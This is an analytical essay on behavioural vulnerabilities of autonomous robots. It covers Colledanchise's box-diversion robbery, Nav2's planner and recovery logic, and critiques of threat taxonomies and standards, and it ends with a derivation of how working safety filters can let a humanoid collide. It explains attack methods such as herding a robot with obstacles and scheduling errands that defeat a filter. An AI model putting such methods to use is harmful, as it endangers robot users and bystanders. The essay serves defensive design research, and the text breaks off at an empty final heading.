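# Behavioural vulnerabilities of autonomous robots and the case for dealing with them in design

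## What a behavioural vulnerability is

A behavioural vulnerability is a weakness in how a robot chooses or carries out its actions that someone can exploit while the robot's hardware and software work as built. The attacker needs no password or malware, and may only have to move an object into the robot's path or give it an order that any customer may give. The subject lies between computer security, which has mostly dealt with intruders in software and networks, and robot safety, which has mostly dealt with faults and accidents. It has become a more practical concern as robots have begun to operate in public. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) reports that DoorDash and Uber Eats have launched sidewalk robot delivery in cities including Los Angeles, Miami and Jersey City.

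In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) called attacks of this sort behaviour threats and argued that roboticists were neglecting them. His best example is a robbery. A two-page version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that November.

### The robot and the boxes

A household robot has collected medicine from a pharmacy and is driving home to the person it assists. Two criminals put cardboard boxes in front of it, and the robot takes another route. They move the boxes to block that route, and the robot changes course again. They repeat this until the only route left runs through an alley, where they steal the robot undisturbed.

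The story is invented, but Colledanchise says he illustrated it with state-of-the-art navigation tools and that the robot could neither finish its task nor detect that anyone was interfering. He doesn't say how many trials he ran, so the example is an argument rather than a measurement. Its details matter because the outcome depends on what the robot's software does between one box and the next.

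Navigation2, or Nav2, is a good stand-in for that software. It is the open-source successor to one of the most popular navigation packages in robotics, and *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works.

Laser scanners and depth cameras first measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and the software then enters the results in a cost map, a grid laid over the ground. *Improving the ROS 2 Navigation Stack with Real-Time Local Costmap Updates* (2024) explains that high values in the grid mark obstacles and low values mark open space. One layer of the map holds known fixtures such as walls, another holds whatever the sensors have just detected, and a third raises the values around each obstacle so that the robot keeps its distance. A box on the pavement becomes a patch of high values. That patch is accurate, but the grid doesn't record who put the box there or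 why. In the version that Macenski and colleagues tested, sensor readings also fade from the map after a while, so that a pedestrian who has walked on is no longer marked as an obstacle. When the thieves carry a box away, its patch fades too, so the map keeps no record that could show a pattern.

Next comes the planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions or a path from a model of the world and a goal. In simplified form, if the robot is at position $x_t$ at time $t$, home is at $g$, and $C_t(c)$ is the current cost of crossing grid cell $c$, the planner returns the path

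$$p_t = \arg\min_{p:\,x_t \to g} \; \sum_{c \in p} C_t(c),$$

that is, the cheapest path from here to home on the map as it stands now. The thieves cannot touch the minimisation. They can change $C_t$, and they do it by hand.

A controller then turns the path into speed and steering commands that move the robot. According to Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*, the planner by default runs again once a second while the robot drives, and skips a run only when the goal is near and the current path is still clear. The robot therefore plans a new route almost as soon as a new box appears.

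Nav2 has a recovery routine for when the planner finds no path or the robot cannot follow the one it has. The software first clears the relevant map and tries again. If that fails, it works through a series of steps: clear both maps, turn a quarter circle on the spot, wait five seconds, and back up thirty centimetres. It gives up after six retries. This routine doesn't help against the thieves because it starts only when planning or driving fails. During the robbery, the robot always finds a route home and can follow it, although the route keeps getting worse.

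An engineer who checked the log of that journey would find that, at every second, the map was correct, the path was the shortest and the robot drove well. Replanning also makes the robot useful. Macenski and colleagues sent two robots through 37.4 miles of busy university campus with a planner that ran once a second. A robot that could not go round boxes would not get down a street when the bins were out for collection.

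### Deliberation, learned policies and safety filters

Most autonomous robots sense, then deliberate, then act, and the walk-through follows that order. Deliberation is the part of a robot's control that decides what to do next. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) sets three conditions for calling a choice of action deliberative. The system must represent its goals explicitly, generate possible courses of action by predicting their effects, and apply some criterion to pick the best. Nav2's planner meets these conditions well enough, since it has a destination, a set of possible paths and a summed cost for comparing them.

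Deliberation can include much more than planning, though. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) summarises a survey by Ingrand and Ghallab that lists six functions: planning, acting, monitoring, observing, goal-reasoning and learning. In the robbery, planning and acting both work correctly. The robot lacks monitoring that would flag several forced detours in a row, or goal-reasoning that would drop the trip home in favour of stopping somewhere busy and calling for help. This suggests that the weakness lies in what the designers left out of the robot's deliberation, so calling it a "flaw" in the planner is a bit misleading.

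Some robots instead use a learned policy, a trained model that maps what the robot senses to what it does. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from UCLA and the company Coco Robotics, describes one for sidewalk robots. The policy takes in recent camera frames, the robot's position and speed, and the distance and direction of the goal, and it outputs a series of waypoints without using a pre-built map. The team trained it on recordings of people driving robots by remote control. Training adjusted the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, which makes the human driver's action $a_t$ as probable as possible given the observation $o_t$.

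It is much harder to say what "correct by its own rules" means for such a policy, because it has no written rule about boxes, only a tendency, fixed in training, to do what human drivers did in scenes that looked similar. He and colleagues point out that their recordings mostly show uneventful driving and rarely show a recovery from a near-failure, so they generated artificial examples of drifting off course, with the right correction attached. Only testing could show whether thieves could herd this particular policy into an alley, but any policy that has learned to go round obstacles towards a goal has a behaviour they could try to exploit. The same is true of vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot movements.

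Whichever of these produces the command, a safety filter can check it before it reaches the motors. The filter is a controller that changes any command that would break a safety rule. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design, in which the filter lets a command through if it meets the rule and otherwise substitutes the nearest one that does. A simple example is Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, which bypasses the cost map and planner, reads the sensors directly, and slows or stops the robot when a collision is imminent.

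A filter of this kind would barely intervene in the robbery. It will keep the robot from hitting the boxes, and perhaps the thieves, but driving down an empty alley at walking pace breaks no rule about distances. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the general problem: an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. The alley is such a state, but no collision rule describes what is wrong with it. Bao and colleagues go further and argue mathematically that a filter can fail even to prevent collisions.

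### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a particular way of using it. In Colledanchise's example, the vulnerability is that anyone on the pavement can set the robot's route by changing what lies in front of it, with no limit on how far it can be diverted from its original route. The exploit is placing boxes in the robot's way to divert it.

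A patch is a change that a program's makers issue after someone finds a flaw in it. If the flaw is a bug, meaning that the program departs from what its designers specified, the patch should make the program do what they specified. Nav2 already does what its designers specified when it goes round a box, so it is less clear what a patch should achieve.

A threat model is a defender's set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can reach and wants. The thieves know roughly where the robot is heading, can reach the street and some cardboard, and want the robot somewhere quiet, so they need very few resources. For their attack on humanoid robots, Bao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which safety filter the robot uses, how the robot's makers have set it, where the obstacles are, and what task the robot is about to do. This person may have bought an identical robot and studied it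 beforehand, but during the attack can only submit a task request, as any ordinary user can. A defence that stops one of these attackers may do nothing against the other, so it helps to check the threat models before comparing two results.

Robots in public places also have to respond to strangers, some of whom will be hostile. Anderson and Shumailov observe in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* that security engineers have usually avoided thinking about "the public", because their systems begin by authenticating people. A cash machine, for example, can require a card and a PIN. But a robot taxi in Naples or Delhi, where people step into the road and raise a hand to slow the traffic, cannot authenticate every driver it meets, "let alone every elephant, dog or cow".

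### Intrusion, false signals and ordinary behaviour

There are three ways to attack a robot, and they differ in what the attacker corrupts.

An attacker can take over a robot's software or hardware. Bao and colleagues cite recently discovered authentication weaknesses in the Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and internal messaging of commercial humanoids. Colledanchise imagines a repair shop that fixes a robot's arm but also tampers with its camera to steal the owner's data. After such an intrusion, the robot is no longer as its maker designed it.

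An attacker can also feed false signals to a robot's sensors without tampering with the robot, so that its software responds sensibly to false information. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, gives lidar spoofing and GPS spoofing as examples. Lidar spoofing interferes with laser ranging and can impair obstacle detection, while GPS spoofing can corrupt the robot's estimate of its position.

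An attacker can also exploit behaviour that is working as built, even when all the signals the robot receives are true. The boxes are one example. Another is the attack by Bao and colleagues, who add an errand to a humanoid's schedule. The robot can do the errand and its original task safely on their own, but doing one after the other can end in a collision. The filter receives accurate information about the robot's state throughout, and the robot's users are entitled to make every request involved.

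The line between false signals and ordinary behaviour is blurry. In an example from Colledanchise, an arsonist replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures of them, so that the surveillance robot on patrol finds nothing missing. Colledanchise gave such a printout to Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returned "fire extinguisher" with a score of 94%. The printout resembles the boxes because the camera is working and the light entering it comes from a real sheet of paper, but it also resembles spoofing because the robot wrongly concludes that there is an extinguisher on the wall. Colledanchise counts it as a behaviour threat, since he includes weaknesses of perception in the category (his full taxonomy is wider still and includes accidents). A narrower definition would require the robot's information about the world to be true when it chooses what to do,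 and would group the printout with the spoofed lidar. Either choice is defensible, but the narrower one would exclude a lot of the experimental work on learned policies, because much of that work alters images or instructions.

The robot's own data also cannot show whether an attack has taken place. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure. Similarly, the boxes produce identical cost maps whether a shopkeeper left them while taking in a delivery or a thief placed them as a trap.

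### Three claims to test

The case for treating these weaknesses as a design problem depends on three claims, any of which could turn out to be wrong.

One is that people can exploit such weaknesses even when nothing in the robot is broken. The robbery shows that this is conceivable. Showing that it works in practice requires examples of robots, simulated or real, that come to harm under attack while their hardware and software work as specified.

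The claim also assumes that makers cannot handle these weaknesses like ordinary bugs. Colledanchise argues that conventional cybersecurity tools alone may not quickly recognise or respond to these attacks, and he describes the box diversion as hard to detect algorithmically because it uses no hardware or software flaw. The claim would be much weaker if manufacturers could record such a weakness in a vulnerability database and fix it with an update, as they do with a faulty password check.

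The last is that design-level measures reduce the weaknesses. A design-level measure is a protection built into a robot's architecture, task rules or operating limits, rather than a patch applied after a flaw is found. Many people recommend such measures. Feng and colleagues want safety and security integrated into system architecture, and Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* includes a researcher's call for safety layers that do not depend on the AI model being right. But these recommendations do not show that the measures work. Bao and colleagues, who trace their attack to the design of the filter, expect the mitigations they propose to reduce the problem without removing it. One of those mitigations, a ban on inserting new errands into tasks already scheduled, would also make the robot less flexible and less efficient. A fair test of any design-level measure therefore has to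 count the useful work it prevents as well as the attacks it stops.

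## The conceptual argument for a separate class of threat

Colledanchise presented behaviour threats as a new kind of threat, in addition to attacks on a robot's hardware and software. He classified behaviour threats by the robot's role in the harm and by how the harm comes about.

### Colledanchise's taxonomy

In threats to robots, the robot is the target. Colledanchise noted that most attacks until then had been plain violence, which is easy to detect because it stops the robot from doing its task. He expected later attackers to attack the robot's intelligence, which would be harder to notice.

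In threats through robots, the attacker uses the robot to reach someone or something else. A robot that works in a hospital or a private office can enter rooms that a stranger can't, so a criminal might fit it with a device that steals data from the building's wireless network.

Accidental threats have no attacker. They arise when, for example, a programmer leaves a bug in the code for the robot's behaviour or a user misspells a request. Colledanchise thought these would probably become the most frequent kind, because robots would have more inexperienced or careless users than attackers.

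His other scheme has four categories, depending on whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes about through physical interaction or through programming:

- Intentional physical attacks include the box robbery, and the arsonist's printed fire extinguishers fit here too.
- Unintentional physical attacks include a mistake by a police drone. A bystander reports trespassers in an abandoned building, who are in fact playing airsoft. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man and fires a Taser at her.
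- Intentional programming attacks include a flood of pizza orders. A criminal uses a bot to order 1,000 pizzas from 50 fully automated pizzerias, all for homes near a hospital. At rush hour the delivery vehicles jam the roads, and the ambulances get stuck.
- Unintentional programming attacks include a misunderstood address. A woman in Ogden, Kansas, tells her driverless car to take her blind father to Manhattan, meaning the town nearby. The car takes him to New York.

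Colledanchise says he separates attacks by intention and by the expertise they need. But "programming" does not reliably indicate expertise, because telling a car to go to Manhattan counts as programming and anyone can do it.

These examples are illustrations, and Colledanchise reports no controlled study of any of them. The 94% that Google's service gave the printed fire extinguisher is its confidence in the label for one picture, not a success rate. The service also returned "orange" at 87%, "coquelicot" (a poppy red) at 81% and "cylinder" at 80%. None of these labels shows whether the extinguisher was real, and "fire extinguisher" is arguably the right label for a picture of one. A patrol robot that relied on that label alone would miss the swap, but one that also measured depth might detect it, since a sheet of paper is flat.

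### Premises and conclusion

Colledanchise doesn't lay out his case as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. Attackers need no knowledge of computer security, so a great many people could carry out these attacks.
2. The robot's hardware and software stay intact, so conventional security tools have nothing to report.
3. The harm is physical and can include deaths.
4. If a vulnerability stays open, somebody will eventually exploit it.
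5. Roboticists therefore have to build protection into the way robots decide what to do, and they have to start before these robots become common.

The claim that these attacks need no computer skill is true of the boxes and the printed pictures. It is less true of the pizza orders, which need someone who can automate purchases, and false of the attack on humanoids by Bao and colleagues, whose attacker may first have to take apart the software of an identical robot. An attack that needs no computer skill can still need knowledge. The thieves with the boxes have to understand how the robot picks its routes, even if they learned it by watching.

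The case for designing protection into a robot is stronger when the harm is harder to reverse, so it doesn't apply equally to every robot. If existing security tools detect nothing wrong, a company could add a new tool after the first attack without redesigning the robot's decision-making. Colledanchise recommends separate programs that watch for anomalies. The risk of physical harm partly answers this objection, because his proposals for recovering from an attack assume that the robot or a rescue team can undo its effects, and nobody can undo a death. Prevention is the only protection against irreversible harm, but if the worst outcome is a stolen pizza, it may be sensible to wait for the first theft and then fix the problem.

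Colledanchise also expects a long period in which nobody can foresee and prevent all of these attacks. That limits what design can achieve, because designers can only rule out attacks, or kinds of outcome, that they have described.

### How these weaknesses differ from bugs

Behavioural vulnerabilities seem to differ from bugs in six ways, so manufacturers may not be able to leave them to the people who already fix bugs.

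| | Software bug | Behavioural vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from specification | The program does something its designers did not specify | The program does what they specified, but the specification leaves something out |
| Access needed | Often an account, a network connection or a port on the machine | Often just a place on the pavement or a customer's account |
| Legitimacy of inputs | Often malformed or unauthorised | Valid when taken one at a time |
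| Dependence on surroundings | The same input usually causes the same fault on every copy | The same action can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another |
| Detection by ordinary tools | Crashes, error messages or code analysis often expose it | The logs show normal operation |
| Repair | Make the program match its specification | Change the specification, often at some cost to useful behaviour |

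The difference over specification matters most, and it already causes confusion about terms. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a mistake in software or hardware that someone can use directly to gain access to a system or network. By that definition the box robbery involves no vulnerability, because the code contains no mistake and the thieves have no access to the robot until they pick it up. The paper also defines quality in robot software as running according to "its design and purpose", but in the robbery the robot fails at its purpose even though the software follows its design.

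Access and legitimate inputs do not clearly separate behaviour threats from ordinary software vulnerabilities. Anyone can trigger some ordinary bugs by filling in a form on a public website. People can also do harm with valid inputs to ordinary software, through what security engineers call business logic vulnerabilities. *Business logic vulnerability*, from the web application security group OWASP, describes these as harmful ways of using an application's legitimate process. One of its examples is a seller that hands over a product before verifying the transaction. OWASP adds that people can often find and exploit such flaws without special tools, and Colledanchise makes a similar point about behaviour threats.

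MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, explains that automatic code analysis tends to miss these flaws because the operations involved produce no clear error in the code. A reviewer needs to know the rules of the business to tell abuse from normal use, just as someone reviewing the robot's log would need to know what the trip was for. MITRE created the entry in 2011, ten years before Colledanchise's paper, and notes a continuing debate about whether these problems are new or are variations on familiar ones, such as poor input checking or steps taken in the wrong order. The same doubt applies to the claim that behaviour threats are a new paradigm, and those who make that claim need to address it.

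The best argument for a separate class is probably that robots depend on their surroundings in a way that web shops don't. A shop keeps the facts that matter, such as whether a payment has arrived, in its own database and can check them before it releases the goods. A robot has no similar way to check whether someone put a box on the pavement in good faith. Anderson and Shumailov suggest that communicating intent may become more important than communicating identity in this sort of interaction, but a robot can't learn either from a cardboard box.

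Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that surroundings matter for three further reasons. The outcome of a robot's action depends on its pose, what it is touching and the materials involved, so a single check before the action can't establish that it is safe. Actions that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Finally, an attack that manipulates the environment, for example by rearranging objects, can keep working across different models and even after software updates. The survey doesn't measure how often these points hold, but the box robbery fits all three.

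*SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid robot security, reports that attacks on a robot's decision-making often trigger no safeguard or error, and that the robot may seem to work normally while it serves the attacker. Its examples are deceptive inputs and tampered training, though, and a model whose training was tampered with was never intact. Colledanchise overstates the difficulty of detection in his own example. He calls the box robbery hard to detect algorithmically, but then sketches a program that would catch it by noticing that the robot is late, which requires only a simple timer. He can fairly claim, however, that security tools don't currently check for late robots.

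### Repairing an over-cautious planner

An example helps in judging whether manufacturers can patch these weaknesses. Suppose a delivery robot's planner stops the robot whenever an object lies within a distance $d$ of its path, and keeps it there until the object has gone. Someone leaves a bag by the kerb, and the robot waits beside it all afternoon. This is a behavioural vulnerability by the table above, because the robot has no fault, the bag really is there, and leaving it took no skill.

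But an engineer could fix it with a modest code change that makes the robot stop only for objects that are in its path or could move into it, and drive slowly past everything else.

Whether stopping for the bag was a bug depends on what the designers specified. If the specification required the robot to stop for anything that might enter its path, the code departed from the specification by stopping for a bag, and the change is an ordinary bug fix. If it required the robot to stop for anything within a metre, the code was right and the specification was bad. The robot, the bag and the repair are identical in both cases. The distinction between a bug and a behavioural vulnerability can therefore depend on the wording of a document, and for some robots nobody will have written one precise enough to settle the question.

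So at least some behavioural vulnerabilities can be patched, and Colledanchise never says otherwise. He expects connected robots to allow quick security updates, but he worries that the same connection gives attackers a way in.

A weaker claim survives. After the update, the robot still stops for things that could move into its path, and those include people. Anyone who wants to stop it can stand in front of it. The designers' problem, in simplified form, is to choose the $d$ that minimises

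$$J(d) = a\,M(d) + b\,N(d),$$

where $M(d)$ is the chance of failing to stop for a real hazard, $N(d)$ is the chance of stopping needlessly, and $a$ and $b$ are the costs of those two errors. A larger $d$ makes $M$ smaller and $N$ bigger. In normal traffic, engineers can estimate both by driving the robot around. An attacker who knows roughly how the robot behaves can make a needless stop almost certain for any useful value of $d$. Lowering $d$ cuts the number of accidental stops and gives the attacker less room to work with, but only a robot that stops for nothing would be immune, and it would run people over. Bao and colleagues describe a similar bind in safety filters, where retuning one parameter trades one way of failing for another.

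How well a patch works therefore depends on whether the behaviour the attacker exploits is also useful. Waiting for a bag was useless, so the engineers lost nothing by removing it. Stopping for people is essential, so the most they can do is limit the damage, for instance by having the robot call an operator after a few minutes. They could send that rule to every robot in an overnight update, as they would a patch. But the rule is also a decision about how the robot should behave, so patching and designing partly overlap.

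### Objections to the category

Colledanchise's taxonomy includes threats that his own definition excludes. He says that software threats fall outside the definition, but his accidental threats include bugs, and his unintentional programming attacks include entering a value in the wrong unit, which he compares to the mistake that destroyed a NASA spacecraft. Both are programming errors. His threats through robots include fitting a robot with a gun, which does not leave the hardware intact. The phrase "unintentional attack" is also odd, since an attack normally needs an attacker.

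A person hurt by a robot may not care whether anyone meant it. Feng and colleagues treat accidental and deliberate disturbances of a robot's hardware together because both can spread through perception, planning and control and cause the same physical harm. Some protections also work against both. A car that asks for confirmation before driving a blind passenger halfway across the country would guard against a slip of the tongue and a cruel prank. But an attacker, unlike someone who misspeaks, can look for a way round the protection. That seems a good enough reason to keep accidents and plain bugs out of the category, even when the defences overlap.

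Some of the examples exploit a robot's routine, or the fact that people can touch it, and have little to do with its decisions. In one, a criminal hides a bomb on a delivery robot for the robot to carry back into the warehouse. Colledanchise points out that this changes neither the robot's hardware and software nor its behaviour. The same would be true of a bomb on a delivery van. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the attack would work on a machine that makes no choices, such as a van on a fixed round or a tram. The bomb attack would work on the van. But thieves can't use boxes to lead a tram into an alley, because it stops at the first one, so that robbery depends on the robot's ability to choose another route.

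The pizza orders are a borderline case. A thousand human drivers would block the roads just as well, so the main weakness is in the ordering systems that accept the orders, although a human dispatcher might have questioned so many orders from around the hospital. A better example is Colledanchise's nurse, who teaches a care robot to lift patients in a way that hurts them. This requires a robot that learns from demonstration, and Colledanchise notes that such robots can't yet tell whether a demonstration hides malicious intent. Of the six numbered examples in his taxonomy, only the nurse and the box robbery clearly have an attacker, an intact robot and a decision process that the attacker exploits.

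Predictability can still matter to this category of threat. USC Viterbi's *How Do We Protect Our Future Robot-Driven Systems from Attackers?* (2024) describes research, supported by the US Office of Naval Research, into whether people can predict what robots will do next by watching them from the sidelines. Royset, one of the researchers, says the aim is to understand how robots make decisions at a higher level and so where they are vulnerable. The box thieves need this sort of prediction because they have to know which way the robot will turn when they block a street, whereas the bomber only needs to know that the robot goes home.

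No evidence supports Colledanchise's assertion that somebody will eventually exploit any open vulnerability. It is surely too strong as a prediction, since many weaknesses in everyday objects go unexploited for decades. It works better as a cautious assumption in a threat model, but that assumption doesn't help a manufacturer choose which weakness to fix first. To choose, the manufacturer needs to estimate the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, the harm a successful one would do and the cost of preventing it.

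Colledanchise says that countermeasures prevent much larger expenses, but he estimates none of these costs for robots. His only loss figure is for card fraud, and it is wrong. He gives $24.26 billion a year for the United States alone, but the title of the press release he cites gives that as the worldwide total. Defending against ordinary intrusions also draws on the same budget. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) lists ten concrete vulnerabilities in a robot's wider system and argues that they can undermine its safety even when its AI model behaves as designed.

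### Safety or security

Safety engineers could fairly say that they have been dealing for years with harm from machines that are working normally. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers risks that arise without a breakdown, when a vehicle's specification leaves something out or a component doesn't perform well enough. It also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. The over-cautious planner would be a routine case under this standard.

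However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. GlobalSpec, which publishes summaries of standards, quotes a draft's example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the check that hands are on the wheel. The box thieves don't fit neatly into either exclusion, because they aren't hacking the vehicle and, unlike that driver, aren't using it.

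A safety analysis might well discover that street clutter can send a robot on a long detour through dangerous places. It would probably underrate the problem, though, because it would ask how often clutter happens to fall that way. Put simply, safety and security engineers assess risk with different sums:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = \sum_{s} P(s)\,H(s), \qquad R_{\text{security}} = \max_{s \in A} H(s).$$

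Here $s$ is a situation the robot might meet, $P(s)$ is how often it arises in ordinary use, $H(s)$ is the harm that follows, and $A$ is the set of situations that an attacker can bring about. A street layout that would occur by chance once in a million trips adds almost nothing to the sum on the left, but a thief can create it deliberately, and its harm may then be the maximum on the right. Real analyses on both sides are more subtle, but an attacker who picks the worst case does make a real difference, and this is the best reason not to leave the subject to safety engineers alone.

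The standard also applies only to road vehicles in series production, so it does not cover household robots. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists a revision that reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and the description in that listing still excludes deliberate abuse.

European machinery law brings the two fields closer together. The Machinery Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2023) requires a machine's instructions to take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to *The regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, control systems must also withstand deliberate attempts to create hazardous situations. Read literally, that could include someone using a stack of boxes to create a hazard. *Stay safe and get compliant*, a trade article from Controls, Drives & Automation, gives 20 January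 2027 as the date for compliance, but the protection it describes is against unauthorised access and tampering through USB ports and networks. It isn't clear that manufacturers will interpret the duty more broadly.

The remedies aren't new either. Computer Weekly points out that aviation, industrial control and medical devices have relied on several independent safety controls for decades, and that the same approach applies to robots with AI. Colledanchise's "new paradigm" looks more like an old safety problem with an adversary added. It still deserves a name if safety standards don't account for deliberate attacks and security tools don't account for the public surroundings in which robots operate.

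### Later definitions

Since 2021, writers have drawn the boundaries in several other places. Ordinary security lists already cover some of Colledanchise's cases. MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* describes recognition systems that don't properly handle inputs constructed to make them detect the wrong thing, which fits the printed fire extinguisher well. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots that use large language models, lists "unsafe plan dispatch", in which the system passes on a plan without checking its speeds and waypoints against safe limits, beside ordinary threats such as eavesdropping on a wireless link. Conventional threat modelling can clearly cover this missing check, but the box robbery is harder to fit because each waypoint could pass the check.

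*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) sorts vulnerabilities into those that start outside the robot, inside it, or in the interaction between the two. The robbery belongs in the third group, because the boxes come from outside and the decision to go round them comes from inside. Ma and colleagues focus on such interactions. They argue that an important class of failures comes from mismatches between a robot's reasoning, its body and its surroundings, and that neither flaws in language models nor classical attacks on machinery explain these failures. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, objects that they don't work out which attacks and defences belong to which component. A list organised by component may miss a failure in which every component did its job, but an engineer who is told only that the whole system is mismatched doesn't know what to change.

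Giaretta and Loutfi (2024), in *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots*, consider how attacks affect a robot's body. Engineers now build many robots from interchangeable parts, and an attack on one part can have very different effects depending on what that part does. If an intruder switches off the arm of a wheeled robot, the robot can no longer pick things up but can still drive safely. If an intruder tampers with the gyroscope of a walking robot, it may fall over and break. Giaretta and Loutfi use "embodiment integrity" to mean the wholeness of the body, which the robot has to preserve. They propose that a robot's control framework should specify how much disruption the robot can tolerate, how much it can compensate for, and which countermeasures to use.

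The framework requires estimates of how much each device matters to each task, how much it matters to keeping the robot intact, and which other devices an intruder could reach through it. In Giaretta and Loutfi's toy example, a robot arm scores only 1 out of 3 for its own importance to the body. But it is very likely to be vulnerable and it connects to the camera, so its overall score is 2.4, the same as the camera's. Giaretta and Loutfi say they picked the input numbers arbitrarily. They have not built the framework yet and plan to try it in simulation first.

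Embodiment integrity is narrower than Colledanchise's idea and mostly different from it, because the attacks that Giaretta and Loutfi analyse begin with a compromised device. During the box robbery every device works properly, so their framework would have no disruption to tolerate or repair. Giaretta and Loutfi come closest to behaviour threats when they mention that an intruder could use a robot's arm to block its own camera, since both parts would still be working. Their list of things a robot must avoid, which currently includes obstacles and stairs, could also include places where thieves could carry the robot off. The robot would then need a way to recognise those places, which is the deliberation that Colledanchise found missing.

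Bao and colleagues draw the tightest boundary, which excludes the bomb, the trip to New York and the printed extinguisher. This lets sceptics check whether a robot still comes to harm when its commands, sensor data and software are all in order, because they can inspect each one separately.

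## Mathematical analysis: how a working safety filter can fail

Bao and colleagues' attack on humanoid robots is a good test of the claim that a robot can come to harm even when nothing in it is broken. They derive a weakness in the safety filter from its equations, then look for it in simulation and on a real robot. The filters they study solve a small optimisation problem at every control cycle.

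### The safety index and the filter

Such a filter needs a number for how near the robot is to a collision. That number is the safety index, $\phi$, and the robot counts as safe while $\phi$ is zero or below. The simplest index is $d_{\min} - d$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance the designers will accept. But this ignores speed, and an arm 20 cm from a shelf is in more danger if it is moving towards the shelf. When the motors control acceleration, designers therefore add a term for speed:

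$$\phi = d_{\min} - d + k v.$$

Here $v$ is the speed of approach, and $k$, in seconds, sets how strongly speed affects $\phi$. A fast arm reaches $\phi = 0$ further from the obstacle than a slow one, so the filter starts to act earlier.

The robot's task controller proposes a command $u_{\text{ref}}$, and the filter replaces it with

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{\phi}(x,u) \le -r.$$

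The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the commands that the motors can carry out, and $x$ is the robot's state, including the positions and speeds of its joints. The filter takes the commands in $\mathcal{U}$ that make the index fall at a rate of at least $r$ and picks the one nearest to the intended command. Bao and colleagues call $r$ the escape rate.

They test seven filters, which differ mainly in how they set $r$. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) uses a fixed rate once the index is positive. The Sublevel Safe Set algorithm (SSS) makes the rate proportional to the index, so a worse violation requires a faster recovery. A control barrier function (CBF) filter uses the same proportional rule but applies it at all times, so the index may rise while it is below zero, but the rise allowed gets slower as the index nears zero. Each of these three also has a relaxed version, which may fall short of the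 required rate at a penalty. The seventh filter, projected SSA, first computes the smallest shortfall that makes the problem solvable and then finds the command nearest to the intended one.

These filters guarantee safety only if the robot starts with the index at or below zero and the filter can always stop the index rising when it reaches zero. Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, point out that the original proof for SSA assumes motors of unlimited strength. With real motors, there may be no safe command that the robot can carry out. They also note that some states count as safe by the distance rule although a collision is already inevitable. Changliu Liu is an author of both papers, so this criticism comes partly from the filters' developers.

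### Required rates that are too low or too high

If the arm brakes with deceleration $a$, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed falls at rate $a$. The index therefore changes at the rate

$$\dot{\phi} = v - k a,$$

and the filter's rule $\dot{\phi} \le -r$ becomes

$$a \ge \frac{v + r}{k}.$$

This rule doesn't require the arm to stop approaching. The index can fall steadily because the arm is slowing down, even as the arm gets closer to the obstacle. If the task controller keeps trying to push the arm forward, the smallest permitted correction is to brake exactly as hard as the rule requires, so $a = (v+r)/k$. Starting from speed $v_0$, the speed after time $t$ is then

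$$v(t) = (v_0 + r)\,e^{-t/k} - r,$$

which reaches zero at $t = k \ln(1 + v_0/r)$. Adding up the distance covered until then gives

$$s = k\left[v_0 - r \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v_0}{r}\right)\right].$$

The arm hits the obstacle if $s$ is greater than its starting distance from the obstacle, even though it obeys the rule throughout. As $r$ approaches zero, $s$ approaches $kv_0$. Bao and colleagues prove a more general version in an appendix: if the index is greater than $d_{\min}$ when the filter starts to act, a low enough rate leads to a collision. For the index used here, their condition is that $kv_0$ exceeds the starting distance.

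Designers can raise $r$, but the motors set a limit. The robot's control authority is the largest fall in the index that its motors can produce, which here is $k a_{\max}$. A command that satisfies the rule exists only if

$$k a_{\max} - r - v \ge 0.$$

If the left side is negative, the optimisation has no solution. A humanoid's control authority also changes with its posture, since the same motor may pull a hand back quickly in one arm position and hardly move it in another.

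Finding a safe command is harder with several obstacles, because a command that moves the wrist away from a shelf may push the elbow into a wall. Each constraint can be satisfiable on its own even when no command satisfies them all. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives an exact test for this. The test takes each possible command's smallest margin across all the constraints and finds the command for which that margin is largest. If this largest value is negative, no safe command exists.

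### An illustration: the braking arm

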